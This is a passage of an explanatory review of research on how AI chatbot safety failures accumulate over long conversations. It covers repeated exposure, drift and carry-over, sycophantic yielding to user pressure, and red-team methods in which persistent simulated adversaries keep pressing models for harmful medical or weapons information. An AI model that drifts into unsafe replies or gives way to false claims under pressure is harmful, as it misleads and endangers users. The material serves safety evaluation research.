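# How safety failures accumulate across multi-turn conversations with AI chatbots

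## What it means for safety failures to accumulate

Multi-turn safety is the study of how AI chatbots behave over a whole conversation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to continue the text they are given. A safety failure is a reply that could contribute to harm, for example by giving dangerous medical advice or encouraging someone to hurt themselves. Developers have mostly checked for such failures one reply at a time. But people talk to chatbots for dozens or hundreds of messages, and a chatbot that handles an isolated question well can still do harm over a long conversation. Researchers who write that failures "accumulate" can mean several things, each of which calls for different evidence.

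In an invented example, a man with a prescription for sleeping tablets tells a chatbot that one no longer works and asks whether he could take two tonight. The chatbot replies that plenty of people adjust their dose a little and that one night is unlikely to hurt. For the next three turns (a turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply), they talk about caffeine, screens and an early meeting. At turn 5, he mentions that he had wine with dinner. The chatbot now warns him properly that he should not exceed the prescribed dose, that alcohol makes the tablets more dangerous, and that he should call a pharmacist or a poison line if he has already taken two.

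Repeated exposure means that each reply is another chance for the chatbot to say something unsafe. This conversation had five replies, and a longer one would have had more. Drift means that the chatbot becomes less careful as the conversation goes on. One might suspect drift if the warning had come at turn 1 and the loose reassurance at turn 5. Carry-over is an earlier reply's lasting effect on what the user believes, decides or does. For example, the man may have swallowed the second tablet straight after turn 1, in which case the good advice at turn 5 came too late. Under the scoring rules of *DailySafe* (2026), a test built from everyday conversations with images, a later correction does not erase earlier unsafe guidance.

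### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model rereads the conversation history, meaning all earlier messages from both sides, before each reply because it keeps no memory of the chat between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, calls the interface "stateless" because the programmer sends the full history with every request. (A newer option, still in beta, stores the history on Anthropic's side for a few minutes.) The chatbot's earlier replies are therefore part of the input to its later ones, so the reassurance from turn 1 was still in the text when the model produced turn 5.

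The same guide notes that earlier replies in the history need not come from the model, because a programmer can write them by hand. This is convenient for developers, and it also lets researchers insert an unsafe reply, or a long run of harmless ones, and observe what the model produces next.

Every message and reply takes up room in the model's context window, which has a fixed size. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes it as the model's working memory. Near the limit, a chat application may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. In a very long conversation, the text the model reads may therefore no longer include the user's early mention of a heart condition or the chatbot's own early warning.

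Whether a model refuses a harmful request depends partly on chance. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software picks among them, usually with some randomness, so the same request can be refused on one attempt and answered helpfully on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four fairly small open models by sending each one 876 harmful requests, 20 times per request, while varying the amount of randomness and the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random choices). Another model classified each reply as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model tested, did not get the same classification all 20 times.

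Developers train models to avoid unsafe replies. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that when someone writes about wanting to hurt themselves, ChatGPT is trained to withhold instructions, acknowledge the person's feelings and steer them toward help. A later method, safe completions, trains the model to help as far as safety limits allow, which may mean giving a partial or general answer instead of refusing.

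Training of this kind makes harmful answers less likely but often leaves a small chance of them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, chose the most probable text at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random draws per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most robust of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These models are small, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to the leading chatbots, but even a low chance of failure per answer can add up over many answers.

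Most safety tests would miss failures that accumulate over a conversation. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) cites reviews which found that safety evaluation consists largely of single-turn tests, which judge one reply to one message in a fresh conversation. Tests that did run over several turns mostly featured users with malicious intent. Mental health testing has a similar gap. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) notes that most evaluations put the user's distress into a single message, although people often disclose distress gradually and indirectly.

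In a multi-turn test, messages and replies alternate, and later replies depend on earlier ones. Human testers are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a second language model play the user, called a simulated user. They also use a language model or classifier, called a model judge, to score the replies for safety. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used both to test AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend or partner. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash played 1,300 invented users and pressed the companion toward a specific bad behaviour, such as manipulation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the companion had given in.

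### Three definitions

Real conversations tend to mix the three kinds of accumulation, so the definitions need to be tight enough to pull them apart.

Repeated exposure means that the chance of at least one unsafe reply rises because there are more replies, even if the hundredth is as safe as the first. Drift means that each new reply becomes more likely to be unsafe as the conversation goes on. Carry-over is the lasting effect of an earlier reply on the user's beliefs, decisions or actions. It can continue after the chatbot has returned to safe replies or the user has closed the app.

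Repeated exposure, drift and carry-over can each occur without the other two. Repeated exposure occurs alone when a chatbot has a fixed chance of failing on each reply and the user ignores everything it writes. An experimenter could isolate drift by writing 29 harmless replies into the history by hand and letting the model produce only the thirtieth. The model then has only one chance to fail, so repeated exposure can't explain a higher failure rate. If the model still fails more often than it does on the same request in a fresh conversation, and nobody acts on the answer, only drift has occurred. Carry-over occurs alone if the man with the tablets logs off after turn 1 and takes two.

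Carry-over can happen even when a judge would mark none of the replies as unsafe. Drawing on clinical experience and published cases, Morrin argues in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) that people can deteriorate through lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from others while no single message looks overtly dangerous.

### The arithmetic

Start with repeated exposure, and suppose every reply has the same chance p of being unsafe, independently of all the others. One reply is safe with probability 1 − p, and n replies in a row are all safe with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

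1 − (1 − p)^n

If each reply had a 1% chance of failure, independent of the other replies, the chance of at least one failure would be about 39% over 50 replies and 63% over 100. Conversations of 100 replies would average one failure each, but some would contain two or three and about 37% would contain none. For short conversations, the chance of at least one failure is close to the number of replies multiplied by the chance per reply. Over five replies, for example, it would be 4.9%, close to 5%.

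The formula applies to measurement errors too. A model judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe replies will flag about 39% of 50-reply conversations in which nothing went wrong, if its errors are independent. The judge's false-alarm rate therefore limits how accurate a count of conversations with at least one failure can be.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) describes an experiment on repeated exposure without drift. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, received 5,694 test prompts five times each in one run and 150 times each in a separate run. It answered each prompt afresh every time, so there was no lengthening conversation in which its behaviour could drift. The share of unsafe replies barely changed, from 7.50% in the first run to 7.54% in the second, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe reply doubled, from 771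 to 1,554.

To add drift, let the failure chance differ from reply to reply. The formula becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where p₁ is the chance for the first reply, p₂ for the second, and so on. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this expression for the risk across many separate requests to a deployed model. The same algebra works for successive replies in one conversation.

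In another invented example, two chatbots both fail 0.5% of the time at turn 1. The steady one stays at that rate, while the drifting one's failure rate rises by half a percentage point per turn, to 1% at turn 2, 1.5% at turn 3 and 10% at turn 20.

| Turns so far | Chance of at least one failure, steady chatbot | Chance of at least one failure, drifting chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
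| 5 | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 24% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 66% |

A single-turn test would give both chatbots the same score, however many prompts it contained. The first row is all it measures.

There is some evidence that this matters when comparing real models. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) scored models on a single-turn and a multi-turn track. The two rankings broadly agreed (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement), but DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third on single messages to eighth in conversations, while GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first. Different drift rates are only one possible reason for these changes in rank, because one track sorted its material by risk domain and the other by conversational mechanism.

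### Why replies are not independent

The simple formula assumes that every reply has the same probability of failing, independently of the others. Replies in a real conversation share a user, a topic and a history, which breaks this assumption in two ways.

First, risk differs between conversations because some requests are far more likely than others to draw a bad answer. In Larsen's closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of copyright-related requests got unstable decisions, while none of the 15 self-harm requests did. If all 5,694 prompts in the Broadwater data had carried the same 7.5% chance of an unsafe reply, about 1,840 should have failed at least once in five attempts, and practically all of them in 150. The actual numbers were 771 and 1,554, so most prompts never failed, even in 150 attempts.

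Using an average failure rate in the formula can therefore be very misleading. Suppose the average is 1% per reply, but one conversation in ten carries a 10% risk per reply and the rest carry none. Over 50 replies, about 10% of conversations will contain a failure, whereas the formula predicts 39%. The high-risk conversations will average about five failures each.

Liao and colleagues' results for AI companions fit this pattern. They ran their scenarios at one, three, five and seven turns. Averaged over ten models, the share of conversations with an unsafe reply rose from 9.8% at one turn to 28.1% at seven. For nine of the ten models, the increase was smaller than the formula predicts from the one-turn rate. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, for instance, failed in 23% of one-turn conversations, which implies 84% at seven turns, but the observed rate was 58%. The exception, MiniMax-M3, slightly exceeded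 its prediction (18.5% against 17%).

The conversation history also makes turns dependent on each other. The model reads its earlier replies before writing the next one, so an unsafe reply may make another more likely, and a refusal may make one less likely. If a first failure makes later ones more likely, the conversation will contain more failures in total, but the chance of having at least one does not change, because the extra failures all come after the first.

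### What would tell them apart

A rising count of failed conversations is compatible with all of the above. Separating drift from repeated exposure requires the hazard, the statistical term for the chance that an event happens at a given step if it has not happened yet. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) estimates the hazard for AI agents over 20 steps, where the event is the agent's first choice of an action that ends its run. For chatbot safety, the event would be the first unsafe reply. Among comparable conversations, a flat hazard points to repeated exposure and a rising one to drift. Plotting the unsafe share of all replies at each turn also helps, because a chatbot that becomes unreliable only after its first failure would have a flat hazard and still drift.

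Some findings are much weaker evidence of drift than they appear. Liao and colleagues report that 84% of the failing seven-turn conversations first failed after turn 1. But if all seven replies were equally risky, about six in seven first failures, or 86%, would still come after turn 1. Combining their timing data with the overall failure rate gives a rough hazard with no upward trend: 5% at turn 1, 6% per turn at turns 2 and 3, 5% at turns 4 and 5, and 3% at turns 6 and 7.

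It doesn't rule out drift either. The figures pool ten models of very uneven quality, and the weakest models and most provocative scenarios fail early and drop out of the calculation. The conversations that remain in later turns are less likely to fail, so a model could be getting worse while the pooled hazard falls. Oddly, roughly 5% of the seven-turn conversations failed at turn 1, half the rate in the one-turn version of the same test. Perhaps the simulated user pushed harder when it had only one message. If so, the one-turn rate was too high a baseline for the comparison with the formula, and some of the shortfall is an artefact.

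*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) has a related selection problem. It examines real ChatGPT conversations of two to five turns in which the first reply had no failure but a later one did. These conversations are useful for studying what late failures look like, but they cannot show that late replies are riskier, because a chatbot equally likely to fail on every reply would also produce many of them.

Safety scores can also fall because the user's messages change. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 at the first turn to 6.5 at the second and 5.5 at the third. The user's messages changed between turns, so the chatbot may have become less careful, the messages may have become harder, or both. To control for this, researchers can send the same message in a fresh conversation and at the end of a long one.

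Sending the same message in a fresh conversation is almost the right control, but OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that earlier messages can change what a later request means. A question about how many tablets come in a packet is ordinary on its own but alarming after a mention of suicide. The same reply may therefore be safe in a fresh conversation and unsafe in a long one, even if the chatbot's behavior hasn't changed. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* describes a study of suicide risk with a better design. Three chatbots received the same user messages in three ways: one at a time with no shared history, all together in a single prompt, and over five turns of dialogue. The single prompt contains everything the user said, without the exchange with the chatbot. If the five-turn version produces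 more unsafe replies than the single prompt, something about the exchange itself is responsible, which is the clearest sign of drift.

Drift seems to be real in at least some systems. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of ChatGPT's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly points to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, offers an answer that violates its safeguards. In May 2026 the company reported that newer training had improved safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm by 50%. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) found that, in a 101-message adversarial experiment, replies kept getting less safe even while the simulated user's messages became milder, so harder messages alone are unlikely to explain the decline.

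A transcript alone cannot establish carry-over. If the man with the tablets writes "ok, thanks" at turn 5, he may have taken one tablet or two. Researchers could test for carry-over directly by randomly assigning people to a sound or an unsound early reply, giving both groups the same later conversation, and comparing what they believe or do at the end. A lasting difference between the groups would be carry-over, even if every reply after the first was faultless. For mental health, Morrin proposes asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view and how strongly they want to continue, and then tracking their sleep and behaviour. Few researchers have done such studies. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of research on health chatbots, found that 64.3% of studies evaluated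 the chatbot's output, 15.7% had people interact with a chatbot under a researcher's direction, and 2.4% (seven studies) documented people using one in ordinary life.

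## How a chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones

A chatbot's developers fix its language model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, before a conversation begins. During the conversation, only the conversation history changes, growing by one message and one reply at every turn. If replies become less safe and the user's latest request is no harder than the first, something in that history is the likely reason.

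Experiments suggest three reasons a chatbot's replies may get worse during a conversation. The chatbot may continue a pattern in its own earlier replies, build on an assumption it made too soon, or give way to a user who repeats a claim or insists on it. These causes can reinforce each other, since once a chatbot gives way, its agreement stays in the conversation history and can influence later replies. Most of the experiments measure wrong answers rather than unsafe ones, so they are better evidence of how a chatbot could drift into unsafe replies than of how often this happens.

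### Continuing a pattern

Language models learn to continue text, and text tends to carry on as it began. After an assistant has just refused four requests, a fifth refusal is therefore more likely. This effect of earlier replies on the probability of later ones is called history dependence.

A Markov chain is a simple mathematical model of how a chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones. In a Markov chain, the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state. Suppose every reply is either safe or unsafe, and that the next reply is unsafe 5% of the time after a safe reply and 60% of the time after an unsafe one (these numbers are invented).

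In the long run, the chatbot switches from safe to unsafe replies as often as it switches back. If u is the unsafe share of replies, then 0.05 × (1 − u) = 0.40 × u, so u = 0.05 / 0.45, or about 11%. Each unsafe reply has a 40% chance of being the last in its run, so an unsafe run lasts 1 / 0.40 = 2.5 replies on average.

If the first reply carries the same 5% risk as any reply after a safe one, the risk rises to 7.8% at turn 2, 9.3% at turn 3 and 10.1% at turn 4, then levels off near 11%. Over 20 replies, this chatbot averages about 2.1 unsafe ones, while a chatbot with a steady 5% risk averages one. Both have a 64% chance of at least one unsafe reply.

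The effect of a single unsafe reply also fades quickly. The next reply is 55 percentage points more likely to be unsafe than it would be after a safe reply, but the difference is only 5 points by the fifth reply afterward. So a chain with fixed probabilities can produce clusters of unsafe replies and some early drift, but a decline that continues for 100 turns requires the probabilities themselves to get worse.

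In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) fitted chains like this to output from Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B, three fairly small models whose internals anyone can inspect. They looked at false answers, refusals and sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy). They call the effect "carryover", but it occurs in the model, not in the user.

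The researchers took questions for each behaviour from two datasets. They sorted each dataset so that similar questions came one after another, split it into conversations of 20 turns, and generated 100 conversations per model and dataset. They wrote the first turn themselves as a demonstration; in the refusal conversations, it demonstrated a refusal. Software labelled the replies by looking for the correct answer or for phrases such as "I'm sorry". A manual check of 900 replies found that 6.5% of the labels were wrong.

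Their measure of history dependence adds the probability that the behaviour continues once present to the probability that it stays absent once absent. If the previous reply makes no difference, the sum is 1. For example, a model that refuses 70% of the time regardless of its previous reply has a 70% chance of refusing again after a refusal and a 30% chance of complying again after complying. Any amount above 1 is how much more likely the behaviour is after a reply that shows it than after one that doesn't. The invented chain has a sum of 1.55, so the difference is 55 percentage points.

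| Behaviour (dataset) | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question after different replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (SORRY-Bench) | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal (Do-Not-Answer) | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy (user is right but doubtful) | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy (user is wrong but confident) | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| False answers (Natural Questions) | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
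| False answers (TriviaQA) | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

The first two columns of numbers average the three models, and the last is for Llama alone.

On SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a chatbot should mostly refuse, Simhi and colleagues found that models refused 90% of the time after a refusal but only 33% of the time after complying. However, the researchers had placed similar requests next to each other, and a model that ignored the history would still tend to treat similar requests alike. Shuffling the requests removed nearly all of the gap. Simhi and colleagues conclude that models' tendency to keep refusing or keep complying depends on a coherent topic. That may be right, but shuffling would also have removed the gap if it came mostly from the similarity of neighbouring requests.

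The last column helps decide between these readings because it compares replies to the same question after different preceding replies. The previous reply still made a difference of 3 to 20 points. That seems a fairer estimate of history dependence than the 57 or 59 points for refusal in the first column. However, it comes from one small model, and the researchers did not assign the preceding replies at random. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had sums between 0.99 and 1.40 when similar questions came in a row, but nobody ran the same-question comparison on them. The researchers also did not test these two models for refusal, because the companies' own filters would have interfered.

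The study also examined the hidden states of the three open models. A hidden state is the long list of numbers a model uses to represent each point in the text as it reads and writes. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the start of answers that showed a given behaviour, did the same for answers that didn't, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for false answers. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, persistence tended to be greater where the angle was larger (a rank correlation of 0.78). The study describes this as a "geometric trap", in which a larger angle means the hidden state has to move further for the model to leave its current behaviour.

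The behaviours these models represent most distinctly are also the ones that persist most, but as the authors acknowledge, this correlation doesn't show that the separation causes the persistence. The 18 points cluster by behaviour, so much of the pattern comes from refusal scoring high on both measures. A bigger problem for the trap explanation is that shuffling the questions nearly eliminated the persistence but hardly changed the angles, so a wide separation is evidently not enough to make a behaviour persist.

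### Committing too early

A chatbot can also go wrong by answering before it knows enough. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave models the same task either whole or in pieces. One maths problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the piecemeal version, a simulated user first asks only how long until the boy is ready. Later messages give the production rate, the target and the melting rate. If a model guesses the missing numbers in its first reply, that guess is still in the conversation when the user provides the real ones.

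The researchers prepared 600 tasks of six types: writing Python code, querying databases, issuing commands to other software, captioning tables, solving maths problems and summarising documents. They ran 15 models on every task ten times per version, producing more than 200,000 conversations. Scores averaged 39% lower, in relative terms, when the task came piecemeal than when it came in one message. GPT-4.1, among the strongest of the 15, fell from 91.7 to 70.7 points out of 100 on maths and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries.

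Rewording explains little of this. When the researchers listed all the pieces in a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance. The suicide-risk study that presented the same user messages in three ways uses a similar comparison. According to *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), systems that look up documents before answering have an additional problem because splitting a question into pieces makes the search fetch different documents, even if the pieces together mean the same thing. But performance also fell in conversations without any document search.

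Performance in the Laban experiment fell mostly because the models became less consistent. Scores on a model's good runs, measured at the 90th percentile, fell by only 16%, while the gap between its good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could still solve the problems, but their success depended much more on how a particular conversation went.

Early answers seem to be part of the reason. For code and maths, where the timing varied enough to analyse, the average score was 30.9 when the first full answer came in the opening fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. All 15 models scored higher when they first answered in the middle fifth than in the opening one. Some models did worse when they first answered in the last fifth rather than the fourth, with OLMo-2-13B dropping 21 points and DeepSeek-R1 dropping 16. This is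 a correlation, and harder problems may lead to both early guesses and low scores. However, even correct programs were 27% longer in the piecemeal version, which is consistent with a model patching its old answer instead of starting again.

A further test shows that the earlier conversation lowers performance even when the model has all the information it needs. After giving the task in pieces, the simulated user restated every piece in one last message. This raised GPT-4o's average over four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still 14 points below the 90.9 it scored when given the same list in a fresh conversation.

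*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes real chats in which a model's earlier replies affected its later ones. In one, a user asked for code that used a method called UMAP to group data, and later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. With its previous reply in the history, the model copied a UMAP setting into the new code and introduced a bug. Without that reply, it wrote the code correctly.

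The 2025 experiment tested models that are now old. The newest were OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in versions from April 2025. Laban's team has since rerun it on more recent models, as The Decoder reports in *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The average drop had shrunk only from 39% to 33%, although some models lost just 10 to 20% on Python tasks. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on five models and found drops of 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16 for Grok 4.5, 19 for the older GPT-4o, 21 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22 for Qwen3-14B. Newer models do better, but the problem has persisted across several generations.

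None of these tasks is about safety. In a health conversation, the equivalent would be advice that a chatbot gives before it knows what else the person has taken. The chatbot in the sleeping-tablet example dropped its early reassurance once the man mentioned wine, whereas the models in these experiments often stuck to their early answers.

### Giving way to the user

In the experiments described so far, the user is cooperative and adds only true information. Real users also make mistakes, suggest their own diagnoses and repeat themselves. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to wrong suggestions, using a method called "stick-or-switch". The model is given a multiple-choice medical question and first chooses between the right answer and a wrong one. If it chooses correctly, the next message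 offers another wrong answer and asks whether to stick or switch. This repeats until the model switches or the wrong answers run out.

The study tested 17 models on two sets of exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA, and on a set of difficult cases published in *JAMA* journals. On MedQA, the models averaged 57.4% accuracy when shown all the options at once, but they chose the right answer at the start and kept it to the end only 41.0% of the time. GPT-5.2 fell only from 90.5% to 89.8% on MedQA and lost only 2 to 3 points on the other two sets. GPT-4o fell from 69.2% to 52.5% on the *JAMA* cases.

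The average overstates the problem for typical models because three Qwen 3 models account for most of the loss. They lost 52 to 64 points on MedQA, where the average loss without them is under 8 points. In a related test, the same three models switched to a new suggestion about half the time, whether it was right or wrong. Perhaps they could not handle the format.

Repeated exposure explains part of the remaining gap. One switch counts as failure for the whole conversation, so a model with a 5% chance of yielding to each wrong suggestion would lose 14% of its right answers over three suggestions without becoming any more likely to yield. Guo and colleagues call the gap between the two formats a "conversation tax". The name fairly describes the user's loss, but the gap alone is not evidence of drift.

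Models were less likely to reject every wrong answer when no right answer was available. In this version, the researchers removed the right answer, so that "none of the above" was correct, and again offered the wrong answers one by one. GPT-5.2 rejected them all for 69.5% of the MedQA questions and about 49% of the questions in each of the other two sets. GPT-4o did so for 41.0% on MedQA and 19.2% on the *JAMA* cases. This matters when someone keeps proposing diagnoses, because the chatbot may have to keep rejecting them without a better one to offer.

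A model that refused every suggestion would also fail, because some suggestions are right. The researchers tested for this by offering a model either the right answer or a second wrong one after it had rejected a first wrong answer. On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 accepted the right answer 92.9% of the time and the wrong one 20.1% of the time, compared with 94.4% and 53.0% for GPT-4o. The two models accepted correct suggestions at similar rates, but GPT-4o was much worse at telling them from wrong ones.

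The users in that study politely offered each option once and asked a neutral question. A University of Arizona study of seven older models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, applied more pressure by repeating false statements over a long conversation and by arguing with increasing force. Kelley reports in *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, the university's own account, that GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the falsehoods and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics. DeepSeek-R1 appeared the easiest to persuade, but mostly because it tended to answer sarcastically and the researchers could not reliably tell what it meant.

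Some models accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again, which the researchers call "reverberation". This is the opposite of the persistence in the Markov chain, because a model that alternates more often than chance has staying probabilities that sum to less than 1. The answer a user ends up with then depends on when they stop asking, and a test that scores only the final reply could miss the problem.

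Four of the seven models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) corrected their errors every time they got a second chance. They could evidently produce the right answer but had failed to give it under pressure. However, a second chance helps only if someone suspects an error and asks again.

In a Rochester Institute of Technology study, even one follow-up nudge increased chatbots' agreement with a false claim by 28 percent (*Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*).

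### Is length itself to blame?

The harm in long conversations could come entirely from earlier errors and pressure, not from length itself. If so, a long conversation full of sound replies would be as safe as a short one. Testing this requires separating three things that normally grow together: the amount of text, what the user has written, and what the model has written.

A falling score over successive turns cannot show that a chatbot's earlier replies made its later ones worse, because the user's messages change too, as they did in *JMedEthicBench*. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' follow-up questions. GPT-5's average score there fell from 75.2 at the first turn to 59.0 at the third and then stayed around 60, but the follow-up questions may have been harder than the first ones.

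Li and colleagues ran the most direct test. They took finished conversations from the piecemeal version of Laban's tasks, kept the user's messages unchanged, and replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged". The same model then wrote the final answer again. To check whether any improvement came just from shortening the history, they also repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply.

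On the 264 conversations chosen for this check, the short replacement raised the average score by 6.9 points and the padded one by 6.8. Removing the model's earlier words helped, but also reducing the length made no measurable difference. The margin of error allows for a length effect of up to about 4 points in either direction. Matching the number of words also does not exactly match the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

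| Comparison | User's information | Length of history | Model's earlier replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laban: one message or many | Same | Different | Different |
| Laban: full restatement after a conversation or in a fresh one | Same, but repeated | Different | Different |
| Simhi: same question after different replies | Same question, earlier ones may differ | Not matched | Different |
| Li: original replies or padded replacements | Same | Nearly the same | Different |
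| Li: short or padded replacements | Same | Different | No real content in either |
| *ThReadMed-QA*: first turn or third | Different | Different | Different |

Replacing the model's own replies with the short placeholder raised scores by just 2.7 points over the full set of nearly 3,000 conversations, but the effect varied by task and model. Scores rose 22 points for issuing software commands and fell 13 points for writing code, presumably because an earlier draft is often useful. DeepSeek V3.2's scores fell 15 points on average. On pass-or-fail tasks, the replacement turned 51% of the failures into passes and 15% of the passes into failures.

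Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the final result. Single bad replies may explain fewer failures than this suggests, because each conversation offered about six replies to try and models vary from run to run even at their least random setting. A stricter check on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B compared each edited conversation with a fresh run of the unedited one. Edits improved the result by 8.5 points on average, with 57 helping, 35 hurting and 127 changing nothing. The effect barely depended on how far back the edited reply was.

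The results from real chats are similar. Huang and colleagues took logged conversations about subjects such as coding, science and business and had four models, including GPT-5.2, regenerate the replies with different amounts of history. GPT-5 judged the new replies. One-sentence summaries of the model's earlier replies often worked as well as or better than the full text, while deleting all the history made replies much worse. About 36% of the later user messages needed no history. These comparisons changed length and content together, so they don't show which mattered, and they measured quality rather than safety.

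Content also plays an important role in a formula from physicists at George Washington University. Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) reported it in October as a way to predict when chatbots go out of control. The formula appears to come from *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), which estimates how many tokens of good output a model produces before it tips into bad output. Earlier text in the conversation brings the tipping point forward if its internal representation points in the same direction as the bad output, and delays it if it points the other way. The formula reduces a network of many layers to one simplified component, and the paper compares it with 18 combinations of model and prompt. It suggests how earlier content influences later output, but it does not forecast the turn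 at which a chatbot will fail, because it counts output tokens rather than turns.

So the objection holds up fairly well for conversations of moderate length. Those in the padding experiment averaged just under six turns, with at most 1,000 tokens per reply, and the results may not apply to drift over a hundred messages. The decline that Salmani and Lewis found in their 101-message experiment could come from length, from the model's own replies or from both.

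Some evidence also suggests that a long history can do harm even when nothing in it is wrong. In Laban and colleagues' summarising task, the simulated user supplied new documents at every turn, tens of thousands of tokens in total. By turn 8, 20% of the models' citations were to documents from that turn, compared with only 8% each for turns 2 and 3. A model could similarly give less weight to a medical condition that a user mentions once near the beginning, even though it is still in the text the model reads.

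## Adversarial tests of long conversations

In conversations of about six turns, the length of the history did not measurably change a chatbot's answers. Most of the evidence about much longer conversations comes from red-teaming, or testing a system by trying to make it fail. A person, or a language model playing one, keeps asking for something the chatbot should refuse. Safety often drops sharply in these tests. It is harder to say how much of the drop would occur with an ordinary user, because an adversary who keeps asking gets more chances and can learn from each refusal.

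### What an attack success rate counts

Red-team studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that end in an unsafe reply. In a single-turn test, an attempt is one message in a fresh conversation. In a multi-turn test, it is usually a whole conversation, which counts as a success if any reply gives the adversary what they wanted. The multi-turn rate therefore reflects repeated chances to fail, even if the chatbot doesn't become less safe as the conversation goes on.

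This effect can be large even without a conversation. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old Meta model, 50 times each, starting afresh every time and with the randomness set very high. For 83% of the prompts, at least one of the 50 replies counted as a success. An earlier study of the same model reported 31% with one reply per prompt, and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods. Plain repetition therefore did nearly as well as the best method, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges and many of the prompts were not really harmful. *MT-JailBench* (2026) likewise warns that one multi-turn method may beat another simply because it has a larger search budget, such as more turns.

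Many attacks also stop as soon as they succeed. *PsychoPass* (2026) analysed 7,525 adversarial conversations with a limit of eight turns. About 70% succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, and every failed attack ran to the limit. Because the longest conversations in such data include all the failed attacks, comparing them with short ones would make longer conversations look safer. To find out whether replies get worse, researchers have to continue past the first unsafe reply and score every reply separately.

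### A persistent adversary over 51 replies

Salmani and Lewis ran adversarial tests of long conversations on three models whose weights anyone can download: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. They used two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice that should come from a professional and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user and was instructed to keep pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

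The paper measures a conversation by its "depth", which counts messages from both sides, starting with the opening request at depth 0. The chatbot's replies fall at odd depths, so depth 11 is the sixth reply and depth 101 is the 51st. The longest conversations had 51 turns, counting a message and its reply as one turn.

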